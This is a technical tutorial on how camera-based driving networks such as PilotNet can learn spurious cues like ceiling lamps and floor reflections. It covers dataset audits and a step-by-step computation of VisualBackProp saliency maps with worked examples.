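# Finding shortcuts in camera-based driving networks with saliency maps and VisualBackProp

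## How a small network steers from camera images

A driving network is a neural network that takes camera images and outputs a steering command, with no separate lane-detection step. Engineers usually train it to copy a human driver, using only the driver's steering as the teaching signal. That signal doesn't show which part of the image to steer by. A network trained in a hall may learn to follow the edge of the track or a row of ceiling lights that runs parallel to it, and its driving on the training track can look identical either way. Engineers look for such mistakes by mapping which pixels a steering command depended on, then changing those parts of the scene and measuring how the steering changes.

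Steering from camera images with a neural network is older than deep learning. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to ALVINN, a shallow network that Dean Pomerleau used to steer a vehicle along public roads around 1989. In 2003 the US defence research agency DARPA funded DAVE, a model car half a metre long whose convolutional network took images from two cameras. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports that DAVE could drive tens of metres across a littered building site, and that it seemed to drive towards the sun whenever the sun was low on the horizon. Two of DAVE's builders joined NVIDIA in 2015 and began work on PilotNet, which was steering a full-size car on public roads a year later.

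Small driving networks often run on small cars. Donkey Car is an open-source design for hobby-sized cars, and roboracer (formerly F1TENTH) is a one-tenth-scale racing platform for research and teaching. Small networks also drive full-size cars, as PilotNet did in a Lincoln MKZ. Among the large driving models of 2025 and 2026, *LaWanle* (2026) names Alpamayo-R1 and AutoVLA, which output a planned path instead of a single steering value. Their developers fine-tuned them by reinforcement learning, using rule-based scores of the path as the reward. Such models also need a navigation signal that indicates the route, as *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) points out, while a network that only has to follow one track does not.

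### One image through PilotNet

*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) described the original network. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) named it PilotNet. The network has nine layers: one that normalises the image, five convolutional layers and three fully connected layers. It outputs a single number.

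In the usual layout the input is an image of 66 rows and 200 columns in three planes, one for brightness and two for colour. The normalisation layer rescales the pixel values by a fixed rule that training does not touch. The first convolutional layer then applies 24 filters. A filter is a small block of weights, here 5 × 5 pixels deep through all three planes, which makes 75 weights and one added constant, the bias. The filter starts in a corner of the image, multiplies each pixel under it by the matching weight, adds up the products, and moves on two pixels to do the same again. For the cell in row *i* and column *j* of the result, counting from zero,

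$$a_{i,j} = \max\Big(0,\; b + \sum_{c=1}^{3}\sum_{u=0}^{4}\sum_{v=0}^{4} w_{c,u,v}\, x_{c,\,2i+u,\,2j+v}\Big)$$

where *x* holds the pixel values, *w* the weights and *b* the bias. The outer step, which replaces every negative sum with zero, goes by the name ReLU (rectified linear unit). The grid of values that one filter produces is a feature map. A filter whose weights are positive on one side and negative on the other gives high values along edges of one orientation and zeros over plain floor. It responds in the same way to a painted line and to the rim of a lamp, if the two have the same contrast.

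The next layer takes the 24 feature maps as its input planes and repeats the operation, and so on through the network. The maps get smaller with each layer.

| Stage | Filter size, step | Output | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | | 3 planes of 66 × 200 | |
| Convolution 1 | 5 × 5, 2 | 24 maps of 31 × 98 | 1,824 |
| Convolution 2 | 5 × 5, 2 | 36 maps of 14 × 47 | 21,636 |
| Convolution 3 | 5 × 5, 2 | 48 maps of 5 × 22 | 43,248 |
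| Convolution 4 | 3 × 3, 1 | 64 maps of 3 × 20 | 27,712 |
| Convolution 5 | 3 × 3, 1 | 64 maps of 1 × 18 | 36,928 |
| Fully connected 1 | | 100 values | 115,300 |
| Fully connected 2 | | 50 values | 5,050 |
| Fully connected 3 | | 10 values | 510 |
| Output | | 1 value | 11 |

The parameter counts in the right-hand column, calculated from the sizes, add up to 252,219. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. This total agrees with the roughly 250 thousand that Bojarski and colleagues reported in 2016. They also counted about 27 million connections. There are about a hundred times as many connections as parameters because each filter applies the same few weights at every position in the image.

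The last feature maps each have one row of 18 cells. Each cell draws on a 61-by-61-pixel patch of the input image, which is only 66 pixels high. If the image includes the ceiling, a cell can therefore respond to a lamp at the top or to the track at the bottom. The cell's position in the row indicates where the feature is horizontally, but its height is encoded only in which of the 64 filters responded.

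The steering head is the part of the network after the convolutions, and it contains nearly half of all the parameters. It flattens the 64 maps, each with 18 cells, into a list of 1,152 numbers, and its first fully connected layer computes 100 different weighted sums of that list. Each sum has a separate weight for every cell of every map, so the same bright shape can push the steering left when it appears on one side of the image and right when it appears on the other. However, Bojarski and colleagues caution that no hard boundary separates the layers that extract features from those that control the steering, because training adjusts all the layers together.

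PilotNet outputs 1/*r*, where *r* is the turning radius in metres. A right turn with a 50-metre radius gives 0.02, and the same turn to the left gives −0.02. Driving straight gives zero, whereas *r* itself would be infinite. Networks for model cars more often output the steering angle directly.

This early version is simpler to study than NVIDIA's later network. The 2020 version takes a larger image, uses residual blocks (groups of layers with a bypass around them) and outputs a path for a separate controller to follow.

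### Behavioural cloning

Behavioural cloning means training a driving network by supervised learning to reproduce a human driver's recorded commands. Someone drives, the car logs each camera image *x* together with the steering command *a* at that moment, and training looks for the parameters θ that make the network's output *F* agree with the log. The usual measure of disagreement is the mean squared error over all *N* images:

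$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(F(x_i;\theta) - a_i\big)^2$$

Backpropagation calculates how a small change in each parameter would change *L*, and the training program repeatedly shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers *L*. *Self Driving RC Car using Behavioral Cloning* (2019) applies the method to a radio-controlled model car. The loss contains only the steering values, so a network that gets them right from the track edge receives the same score as one that gets them right from the lamps.

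NVIDIA's team had collected about 72 hours of driving by March 2016. They kept only the stretches where the driver stayed in lane, and they raised the share of curves so that the network would not be biased towards driving straight. Because a competent driver rarely strays, the data contained few examples of how to steer near the edge of the lane. A network's own small errors will take the car there, where the camera images differ from those it trained on, a problem Tampuu and colleagues discuss as distribution shift. NVIDIA therefore added pictures from two side cameras and artificially shifted and rotated images, each paired with a steering command that would return the car to its proper position within two seconds.

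### Open-loop error and closed-loop tests

Open-loop error is the difference between predicted and recorded steering on stored images. It takes little computation, and the training loss is one example. In a closed-loop test, the network drives on a real track or in a simulator, so its commands affect the images it receives next. NVIDIA's first simulator moved a virtual car according to the network's commands, warped the recorded video to match, and counted an intervention whenever the car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre. Each intervention counted as six seconds, so ten interventions in ten minutes gave 90% autonomy. On a typical road trip near the company's New Jersey office, the real car steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns.

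A network can have low open-loop error, meaning it predicts steering accurately on recorded images, and still drive badly. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 networks in a driving simulator with different data, network depths and loss functions. They compared each network's steering error with its success at reaching a destination in an unfamiliar town. Even among the better half of the models, the correlation between squared error and success had a magnitude of only 0.39 on ordinary forward-camera recordings. It rose to 0.77 when the recordings also included views from cameras turned to the sides. Two of the networks had similar prediction errors, yet one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every one.

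Part of the reason is that an average hides how errors add up. Suppose one network is always wrong by 0.01 per metre in the same direction, and another is wrong by the same amount but to alternate sides from frame to frame. Their squared errors are equal, but the second car only wobbles slightly, while the first drifts sideways by roughly 0.01 × *s*²/2 over a distance of *s* metres if nothing corrects it. After about 14 metres, it is a metre off course.

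The mismatch between open-loop error and driving performance also appears on small hardware. In *Depth Matters* (2025), Clement, Farsang and colleagues trained 20 networks, most of them on depth as well as colour images, to drive a roboracer car on indoor tracks. They then had the promising ones attempt five consecutive laps. The network with the lowest open-loop error failed, while four others finished, including one whose error was 1.5 times as large. The test used only one track and a pass-or-fail score, so the evidence is limited, but it agrees with the simulator study. For the large models, *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports that simple distance errors still show no reliable correlation with closed-loop scores. A newer composite score has a much stronger rank correlation of 0.90, though across only eight methods.

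### Shortcuts, spurious cues and intended cues

A network can drive well and still rely on the wrong cue. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on the training data and on test data from the same source, but fails on data that differ systematically. In its toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network classified new pictures with the same layout almost perfectly, but did no better than guessing when the shapes switched corners, because it had learned their position and ignored their shape.

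Geirhos and colleagues call the feature behind such a rule a shortcut feature, and the one the designer had in mind an intended feature. For driving, the corresponding terms are spurious cue and intended cue. An intended cue is what the designer wants the network to steer by, such as lane lines or the edge of the track. A spurious cue is an image feature that goes with the correct steering in the training data but does not determine it. A shortcut is a learned rule that relies on a spurious cue. Which cues count as intended is a human judgment, and a line of parked cars may be sensible to steer by on an unmarked street. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this subjectivity, and they also note that a convolutional network, unlike their fully connected one, could not have learned the position shortcut. A PilotNet-type network can learn a position shortcut despite its convolutional layers, because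 its steering head has a separate weight for every horizontal position, and it could hardly steer without those weights.

A low error on held-out frames from the same room is weak evidence of what the network uses. If the lamps and the track edge indicate the same steering in every frame of the recording, a network that follows the lamps will make the same predictions as one that follows the edge, and testing on more of these frames won't distinguish them. Splitting the frames at random makes the test even weaker. At the roboracer study's frame rate of 30 frames a second and top speed of 0.9 metres a second, the car moves only three centimetres between images, so a random split puts near-copies of the training images into the test set. Holding out whole laps fixes that problem, but the test still can't distinguish the two networks because the lamps are in the same places on every lap.

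A closed-loop test in the same room has the same weakness, and NVIDIA had a similar problem in mid-2019. The team's newer simulator also warped recorded video to show the view from the simulated car's position, and the warping bent lampposts and other upright objects. Scores in the simulator kept rising while driving on the road grew less stable. One clue was that networks trained only to stay in lane made perfect lane changes in simulation wherever the human in the recording had changed lanes. The networks were using the distortions to steer, since these varied with the simulated car's distance from the human's path.

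To measure how much a network steers by distortions in the replayed images rather than by the road, Bojarski and colleagues recorded the same parkway twice, with a human driving close to the left edge of the lane once and the right edge once. A network that steers by the road should hold the centre in both replays, while one that steers by the distortions should follow the human's path. On a scale where 0% means the human's path had no influence and 100% means the network drove exactly where the human did, their networks had often scored above 50%. Networks trained on hand-marked lane centres instead of the human's path scored below 5% and drove well on the road.

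Large models can take shortcuts too. *Comfortably Stuck* cites work in which models given a target point on the route learned to steer by following it. A small network on an indoor track has many possible spurious cues, and testing each one by hand is slow. A saliency map is an image-sized grid of scores meant to show how much each pixel mattered to the network's output. Laid over the camera image, it suggests which cue to test first. VisualBackProp builds such a map from the feature maps that the network has already computed. Bojarski, Firner and colleagues presented it in *VisualBackProp* (2016) as a debugging tool for steering networks.

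## How overhead lights become a steering cue

Ceiling lamps are usually the brightest things in an indoor camera image, and they hang in the same places on every lap. Their light can indicate the correct steering in three ways. The lamps can act as landmarks, their reflections can form bright shapes on the floor, and the overall image brightness can vary along the track. These links depend on how the training data was recorded, and switching a light on or off or moving a window blind can break them.

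### Lamps as landmarks

On a closed track driven in one direction, the correct steering depends mostly on where the car is, so anything that reveals the car's position also indicates how to steer. *Fast indoor 2D localization using ceiling lights* (2021) describes a racing model car that deliberately uses lamps this way. A Raspberry Pi 3, a small hobby computer, takes images from a fisheye camera pointed at the ceiling and calculates the car's position to within a few centimetres in about a millisecond. The car reached about 22 miles per hour on the front straight of a small track. Hackaday's *Fast indoor robot watches ceiling lights instead of the road* (2021) compares the method to a fast indoor GPS. Because the car uses a hand-written algorithm, it shows that lamps can reveal position, but not that a driving network will learn to use them.

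A driving network's forward-facing camera often captures some of the ceiling. If the camera is 15 centimetres above the floor and its image extends 20 degrees above the horizontal, a lamp on a three-metre ceiling is in view when it is more than about eight metres ahead. At that distance, turning the car by five degrees shifts the lamp's bearing by five degrees, while moving the car 10 centimetres sideways shifts it by only 0.7 degrees. The same sideways move shifts the bearing of a mark on the track one metre ahead by nearly six degrees. Distant lamps are a much better cue to the car's heading than to its distance from the track edge. A network could learn to steer through bends using the lamps and still need the edge for small corrections.

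When every lap is recorded in one room, the lamps stay in the same places relative to the track. If the car also always drives in the same direction, each view of the lamps goes with one bend. In a symmetrical hall, laps in the other direction would pair similar views with opposite turns. Consistent driving strengthens the link between the lamps and the steering. Donkey Car's *Train an autopilot with Keras* recommends collecting 10 to 20 laps of good data, or 5,000 to 20,000 images, and driving as consistently as possible. That is sensible advice for training on little data, but it also means every lap pairs the same view of the ceiling with nearly the same steering command. If the driver sometimes wandered and recovered, some frames would show almost the same ceiling with different steering.

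### Reflections on the floor

A polished floor acts as a weak mirror. If a lamp hangs at height *H* and horizontal distance *D* from a camera at height *h*, its reflection appears on the floor at a distance of

$$d = \frac{D\,h}{H+h}$$

from the camera. With a lamp three metres up and eight metres away, and a camera at 15 centimetres, *d* is 38 centimetres. The lamp produces a bright patch just in front of the car, among the lane lines. A camera tilted down towards the track can pick up this patch even when the lamp itself is outside the image. A row of lamps parallel to a straight leaves a row of patches parallel to the lane, and the filters that pick up the tape can pick up the patches too.

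This link holds only if the floor finish and lamps are the same in every recording session. Sunlight from a window also makes reflections, which move during the day, so a recording made within one hour of the afternoon shows them in only one place. Such glare repeatedly threw a Donkey Car off course on a glossy floor in 2019. A strong reflection also hides the tape beneath it, so it can add a false cue and remove the intended one in the same frame.

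### Brightness and exposure

Because PilotNet's normalisation is fixed, a brighter room produces larger inputs. Over a plain grey patch of brightness *x*, a filter with bias *b* and weights that sum to *S* outputs max(0, *b* + *Sx*). If *S* is positive, this output rises with brightness once it is above zero. The steering head can use such outputs to tell a bright stretch of track from a dark one.

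Brightness can vary this much in a real room. *Using Adversarial Defense Methods to Improve the Performance of Deep-Neural-Network-Controlled Automatic Driving* (Camara, 2022) reports light readings from five points on an indoor Donkey Car track. With the lights turned up, the readings ranged from 60 to 110 lux, so brightness alone would have narrowed down the car's position. With the lights dimmed, they ranged only from 19 to 21 lux.

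Camara trained networks only on images from the dim room. One trained on 20 laps drove two laps there without a collision. Under the brighter lights, it collided five times in two laps, and a network trained on 40 laps collided four times. The light had been almost uniform during training, so brightness could hardly have been a position cue. The crashes are evidence that driving networks can fail when the light changes, but they don't show which cue the networks had learned. Each network also drove only two laps in each lighting condition.

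Automatic exposure can create a brightness cue even under steady lamps. When a bright lamp enters the view, the camera shortens its exposure and the floor looks darker in the image. The floor's brightness then depends on which lamps are in front of the car, even if the engineer later crops out the ceiling. Recording at one time of day, with the same lamps on, makes this pattern repeat on every lap.

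### A worked example with a lamp and a lane

Suppose the correct steering *y* is either −1 (left) or +1 (right). A lamp cue *L* always equals *y*. A lane cue *R* equals *y* in 90% of frames and is 0 in the rest, where glare hides the lane. The model is a weighted sum of the two cues, *aL* + *bR*, and least squares chooses the weights that minimise the mean squared error. Since *y*² is always 1, that error is

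$$E(a,b) = 0.9\,(a+b-1)^2 + 0.1\,(a-1)^2$$

The first term covers the frames with a visible lane and the second covers the frames with glare. Both terms are zero only if *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, so least squares puts all the weight on the lamp. The error on held-out frames from the same room is also zero.

When the lamps are off, *L* is 0 in every frame, so the model outputs 0 and the car goes straight at every bend. The lane is still visible in at least nine frames out of ten, and it never indicated the wrong direction during training. The model ignores it because the lamp cue already accounted for all the steering in training. A model that used only the lane would have had a training error of 0.1, so an engineer comparing the two scores would have chosen the model that follows the lamps.

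### What real training adds

Least squares finds the best weights in one calculation, while a neural network approaches them in small steps. If both weights in the example start at zero and follow the gradient, they rise together at first because both cues agree with the steering in most frames. They soon reach about *a* = 0.53 and *b* = 0.50, where the error has fallen to 0.023. Weight then shifts from the lane to the lamp about 38 times more slowly, so training may stop before the shift is complete.

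| Weights | Error with lamps on | Steering with lamps off |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp only (*a* = 1, *b* = 0) | 0 | Straight ahead in every frame |
| Both (*a* = 0.53, *b* = 0.50) | 0.023 | Half strength where the lane is visible, otherwise straight |
| Lane only (*a* = 0, *b* = 1) | 0.1 | Correct where the lane is visible, otherwise straight |

Partial reliance on both cues is harder to notice than a complete shortcut. With the lamps off, a car that steers half as sharply as it should may still get round gentle curves and run wide only on tight ones.

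High contrast also makes the network rely more on the lamp. Suppose both cues are correct in every frame, but the lamp signal is three times as strong, so that *L* = 3*y* and *R* = *y*. Any weights with 3*a* + *b* = 1 then give zero error. Gradient descent from zero reaches *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1, because each weight grows in proportion to the strength of its input. The lamp then supplies 90% of the steering, although the lane alone would have been just as accurate.

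Training also tends to favour simple features, as in the star-and-moon example from Geirhos and colleagues. A lamp is a compact bright shape that a single filter can detect, whereas a worn or partly hidden lane line may take several layers to recognise. A real network has many more weights than this linear model and does not start from zero, so the calculation illustrates the tendency, but we can't use it to predict how strong the tendency will be.

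### Evidence from imitation learning

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a simple case of the same error. A light on a car's dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network whose input images include the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on, which gives a low training error. It fails on the road because no human is there to press the brake first. A network trained on images with the dashboard masked out has less information but drives better.

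De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on five simulated tasks: a car that must climb out of a valley (MountainCar), a one-legged robot and three Atari games. They trained pairs of networks with the same design on the same demonstrations, but one network in each pair also received the demonstrator's previous action, which in the games appeared as a small symbol on the screen. All the networks reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations. When the networks had to act for themselves, those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others, or never caught up. In Pong, the network with the symbol had lower held-out error but scored lower in play.

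De Haan and colleagues reproduced driving results from Dequan Wang and colleagues, who had trained networks on overhead images in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with or without the car's recent path. The version with the path predicted held-out actions better (perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better) but drove worse. It averaged 6.49 collisions against 3.38 and covered about half the distance between recorded failures or stops.

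The distance scores were 145 with the path and 269 without it, and interventions averaged 2.94 with the path and 1.30 without it. Collision counts varied widely, with a spread of 5.72 for the version with the path, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) notes that the five tasks were simplified environments with the misleading cue added on purpose. Lamps also differ from a brake light, which comes on because of the driver's action, in that they correlate with steering because both depend on where the car is. In both cases, the network can predict the human's command from something that did not cause it. Near the track edge, where the human rarely drove, distant lamps look much as they do from the middle, but the correct steering is different. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions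 for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, describe the same combination of low open-loop error and poor closed-loop performance.

Codevilla and a different set of co-authors, including Santana, found a related error in a more realistic driving simulator and reported it in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019). They trained networks on recordings of an automated expert driver in one simulated town. The networks received a camera image, the car's speed and a route command. The NoCrash test consisted of 25 trips at each of three traffic levels, and a trip ended in failure if the car had a substantial collision. On empty roads, the best network completed 97% of trips in the training town and weather, and 90% in a new town and new weather. In dense traffic, the figures were 42% and 24%.

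Many failures came from what the team calls the inertia problem. A stopped car in the training data nearly always stays stopped in the next frame, for example at a red light. The networks learned to link low speed with not accelerating, and some cars stopped and never set off again. The share of trips that failed this way grew with the amount of training data, because more recordings with the same bias gave the networks more examples of the spurious link. In most conditions, training on 10 hours of driving gave the best results, though the team also tried 50 and 100 hours. Training the network to also predict the car's speed from the image raised success on empty roads in new conditions from 66% to 90%, but some cars still got stuck.

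Codevilla and colleagues also trained the same network 12 times on the same data, changing only the random seed. Success rates in traffic varied by up to 42%. Another network trained on the same frames may rely on the lamps less, so one crash with the lamps off is weak evidence about a dataset.

### Overinterpretation in image classifiers

Spurious cues can also be too scattered for a person to recognise. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) studied classifiers, networks that assign each picture to a category, in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. They call it overinterpretation when a classifier finds strong evidence for a category in parts of an image that mean nothing to a person.

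One method removes pixels from an image, starting with those that matter least to the classifier's confidence, to find a small set that keeps the confidence above a chosen threshold. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, less than 5% of the pixels was enough on average for 99% confidence. On the larger photographs of ImageNet, a standard network needed about 9% of the image for 90% confidence. The remaining pixels clustered along the image borders, although the objects are often near the centre. In pictures of a traffic light and a street sign, the remaining pixels were in the sky.

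To check that these pixels carried information, the team trained new networks on images with all but the selected 5% blanked out. One type of network scored 95.0% on similarly reduced test images, compared with 95.2% when trained and tested on full images. With a random 5% of pixels, it scored 51%. Four people who looked at the selected pixels averaged 19%, where guessing would give 10%.

These results have limits. The original classifier chose which pixels to keep, so their arrangement may itself reveal the category. Carter and colleagues also traced one cluster of pixels, along the bottom border of the CIFAR-10 images, to the way their method breaks ties. None of the networks steered a car. The experiment still shows that a network can be highly accurate on held-out images while relying on fragments of background. In MIT's *Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models*, Carter calls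 overinterpretation "a dataset problem". Training on part of each image is also a useful way to examine a driving dataset.

### Auditing a dataset for suspect cues

An engineer can look for suspect cues before training the full network or computing any map.

1. List the conditions of every recording session: the room, the driving direction, the time of day, which lamps were on, and the camera's angle and exposure setting. Anything that never changed could have become a cue. A light meter at several points on the track will show whether brightness varies with position.
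2. Calculate a few simple numbers for each frame, such as its average brightness, the horizontal position of the brightest patch near the top, and the number of pure white pixels on the floor. Plot each one against the steering command. A plot is safer than a single correlation, because a lamp straight ahead may go with a left turn at one end of the hall and a right turn at the other.
3. Check the balance of turns. Camara's circuit had only one right-hand bend, so any lamp visible only from that bend would have gone with steering right.
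4. Train one small network on the ceiling part of the images and another on the floor part, and test both on whole laps held out from training. Compare their errors with that of always predicting the average command. In the worked example, with equal numbers of left and right turns, the errors would be 0 for the lamp, 0.1 for the lane and 1 for the average. A low error from the ceiling alone means that the full network could learn to steer by it. A low error from the floor alone does not rule out reflections.
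5. Count the frames in which the cues disagree, such as those with the lamps off or with the car recovering from the track edge. The worked example had none. If the lamps had been off in a tenth of its frames, least squares would have given the lane a weight of 0.53 instead of 0.

The audit cannot establish which cue a trained network will use. In the MountainCar task, de Haan and colleagues measured how much information each input shared with the demonstrator's action. The two inputs that determined the action shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits with it, and the misleading input shared 0.654 bits. Ranking the inputs by these numbers would have placed the misleading input above one of the two that determined the action.

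## Computing a VisualBackProp map, step by step

An audit of the recordings yields a list of suspect cues, and the trained network may rely on any of them. A VisualBackProp map helps narrow the list by marking the parts of an image where the convolutional layers responded strongly. Bojarski and colleagues at NVIDIA built the method in 2016 to debug the company's steering networks. They wanted to see the maps while the car was driving, so they designed the method to take less computation than one forward pass, the calculation that turns an image into a steering command. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) reports that it ran on the test car's own computer, an NVIDIA DRIVE PX 2. A monitor in the car showed the camera image, with a green rectangle around the part the network received, and below it a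 picture of the salient regions.

Because the maps take so little computation, the team could also produce them during training. One series shows the map for one road image after 0.1, 0.5, 1, 4, 16 and 32 epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. The lane markings gradually stand out from the rest of the scene.

### Why the method combines deep and shallow layers

Bojarski and colleagues start from the intuition that deeper feature maps hold less irrelevant information. PilotNet's first layer responds to lamps and lane lines alike. Later layers combine these responses, and training favours the combinations that help predict steering. The deepest maps should therefore contain mostly relevant information, but they are very coarse. In PilotNet's last maps, a lamp and the tape directly below it fall into the same cell, while the first layer's maps can separate them.

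VisualBackProp multiplies maps from deep and shallow layers, so a detail from a shallow layer remains only where the deeper layers also responded. The calculation runs backwards from the deepest convolutional layer, below the steering head, to the image. It passes activations back without computing gradients and doesn't use the steering head's weights.

### The algorithm

The network first processes the image as usual, and the program keeps the feature maps of every convolutional layer after ReLU. Number these layers from 1, next to the image, to *L*, the deepest. For a layer *l* with *C* feature maps, the program averages the activations *a* of all the maps, cell by cell:

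$$A_l(i,j)=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} a_{l,c}(i,j)$$

It then enlarges the deepest average to the size of the layer below by deconvolution, which follows the geometry of a convolution in reverse. In the forward pass, the cell in row *i* and column *j* read a patch of *k* × *k* cells that began at row *si* and column *sj* of the layer below. Here *k* is the filter size and *s* is the stride, the number of cells that the filter moves at each step. Deconvolution with all weights set to 1 and all biases to 0 copies the cell's value into every cell of that patch, and adds the copies together where patches overlap:

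$$(U_l M)(p,q)=\sum_{\substack{i,j\,:\\ 0\le p-si<k,\; 0\le q-sj<k}} M(i,j)$$

The program multiplies the enlarged map, cell by cell, by the average of the layer below. It enlarges the product in turn, using that layer's own filter size and stride, and continues down to layer 1:

$$M_L=A_L,\qquad M_{l-1}=A_{l-1}\odot U_l M_l\quad\text{for } l=L,\dots,2$$

The symbol ⊙ stands for cell-by-cell multiplication. One more enlargement produces a map *S* of the same size as the image, and a final step rescales it to run from 0 to 1:

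$$S=U_1M_1,\qquad V=\frac{S-\min S}{\max S-\min S}$$

In pseudocode, the whole method takes a few lines:

```
run the network on the image; keep maps[1..L] after ReLU
mask = average(maps[L])
for l = L down to 2:
    mask = deconvolve(mask, all-ones filter, size k[l], stride s[l])
    mask = mask * average(maps[l-1])
mask = deconvolve(mask, all-ones filter, size k[1], stride s[1])
mask = (mask - min(mask)) / (max(mask) - min(mask))
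```

The method needs little computation because it first reduces each layer to a single map. For PilotNet, the averaging takes about 107,000 additions, the deconvolutions about 96,000 and the products about 4,000 multiplications. The forward pass involves about 27 million connections, so it takes roughly 130 times as many operations.

### A worked example with a lamp and a lane line

Take a network with two convolutional layers. The deep layer's average is a 2 × 2 map, and the average of the layer below is a 4 × 4 map:

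$$A_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.1\\0.2&0.4\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&1\\0&0&0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The 1 in the top left corner of the larger map is a lamp. The 1 and the 2 at the bottom right are a lane line, which grows stronger towards the car. With 2 × 2 filters and a stride of 2, the patches don't overlap, so the deconvolution copies each deep value into a block of four cells:

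$$U_2A_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.6&0.1&0.1\\0.6&0.6&0.1&0.1\\0.2&0.2&0.4&0.4\\0.2&0.2&0.4&0.4\end{pmatrix}$$

The lamp's product is 1 × 0.6 = 0.6. The two lane cells give 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 and 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, and every other cell gives zero. To keep the example small, suppose that the 4 × 4 map is already the size of the image. Dividing by the largest product, 0.8, then gives the final scores:

| Cell | Shallow average | Deep average | Product | Final score |
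|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp (row 1, column 1) | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Lane (row 3, column 4) | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Lane (row 4, column 4) | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |

With the shallow map alone, the lamp would have scored half as much as the strongest lane cell. The deep layer responded more strongly in the lamp's quarter of the image, which raised the lamp's score to 0.75 of the lane cell's. That is high enough to justify testing the lamp, but the score doesn't measure the lamp's share of the steering command, so the lamp could have a large effect on the steering or none.

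### The theoretical justification

Bojarski and colleagues support the method with a calculation of how much each pixel contributes to the last feature maps. They treat the forward pass as a flow. Each pixel sends out its value, each connection multiplies the flow by its weight, and each neuron subtracts a fixed amount, set by its bias, before it sends on the rest. A neuron whose total input is below that amount sends nothing. Without biases or ReLU, the contribution of a pixel *X* with value *v* would be a sum over all the paths *P* that lead from it to the last convolutional layer:

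$$\phi(X)=v(X)\sum_{P}\prod_{e\in P} w_e$$

Here *w* is the weight of each connection *e* along the path. To account for the biases, the team divides each neuron's loss among its inputs in proportion to their size. Every weight then shrinks by a fraction that depends on *a*, the activation of the neuron that the connection leads to, and *b*, the amount that this neuron subtracts:

$$\phi(X)=v(X)\sum_{P}\prod_{e\in P}\frac{a_e}{a_e+b_e}\,w_e$$

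The main theorem establishes that VisualBackProp computes a simpler quantity, with one constant *c* for all pixels:

$$\phi_{\mathrm{VBP}}(X)=c\,v(X)\sum_{P}\prod_{e\in P}a_e$$

Both expressions add up the same paths and give zero to any path through an inactive neuron, but VisualBackProp leaves out the factor *w*/(*a* + *b*) for each connection. For example, suppose a neuron with no bias has two inputs, a lamp cell and a lane cell, both with activation 1, and their weights are 0.9 and 0.1. The lamp cell contributes nine tenths of the neuron's activation, but VisualBackProp scores the two cells equally. A negative weight can also make a path's contribution negative, while the VisualBackProp score is never below zero.

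The theorem by Bojarski and colleagues establishes what the method calculates, but it doesn't limit how far that value can be from the pixel's contribution. The evidence that the gap is small is empirical. A slower variant that computes the contribution exactly gave maps with no visible difference. Bojarski and colleagues suggest, without proof, that the two measures may rank pixels in nearly the same order. They describe their results as theoretical guarantees, but Tampuu and colleagues more fairly class the method as a computationally efficient heuristic.

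The derivation also assumes that all activations are ReLU and that the network has no pooling layers, which shrink a map by keeping one value from each patch. It assumes a stride of 1, though the team notes that the same analysis works for other strides, and it neglects neurons at the borders of the maps. The team deliberately measures contribution instead of sensitivity, which is how much a small change in a pixel would change the result. By this definition, a black pixel with the value 0 contributes nothing, even if painting it white would turn the car.

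The theorem's formula multiplies each pixel's score by the pixel's own value, but public programs often leave this step out. Peng's *Heat Map for Self-driving Model* gives complete code for a Donkey Car network, and *visual_back_prop.py* is a script for a PilotNet-type network. Both programs stop after the last enlargement. Multiplying by brightness would raise the score of every lamp and remove black tape from the map, so leaving the step out is safer for indoor work.

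### The comparison with layer-wise relevance propagation

Bojarski and colleagues compared their maps with those of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older method that passes the output value back through the network and splits it among the neurons that produced it. They used two steering networks trained on road recordings from the online education company Udacity, and a network with eight convolutional layers that sorts 125 × 125 pixel images of German traffic signs into 43 categories. They set LRP's ε, a constant that keeps its divisions numerically stable, to 100.

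The maps from the two methods looked similar, but the team judged this by eye and gave no numerical measure of agreement, so it could have missed small but important differences. Even maps that match can both be wrong about what the network uses.

On a GTX 970M, a laptop graphics chip, a VisualBackProp map took 2.0 milliseconds and an LRP map took 24.6. A camera running at 30 frames a second delivers a new image every 33 milliseconds, so LRP would have left less than 9 milliseconds for the driving network and everything else. These times depend on the chip, the network and the code, so they don't carry over to a Raspberry Pi. The difference hardly matters for an engineer who analyses a recorded drive overnight.

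### Which layers to include

The published method uses every convolutional layer. Without the deepest layers, the map keeps more irrelevant detail, and without the shallow ones, it is blurrier. In the worked example, a map made from the deep layer alone would give its highest score to the whole top left quarter and would not show the lane line as a line.

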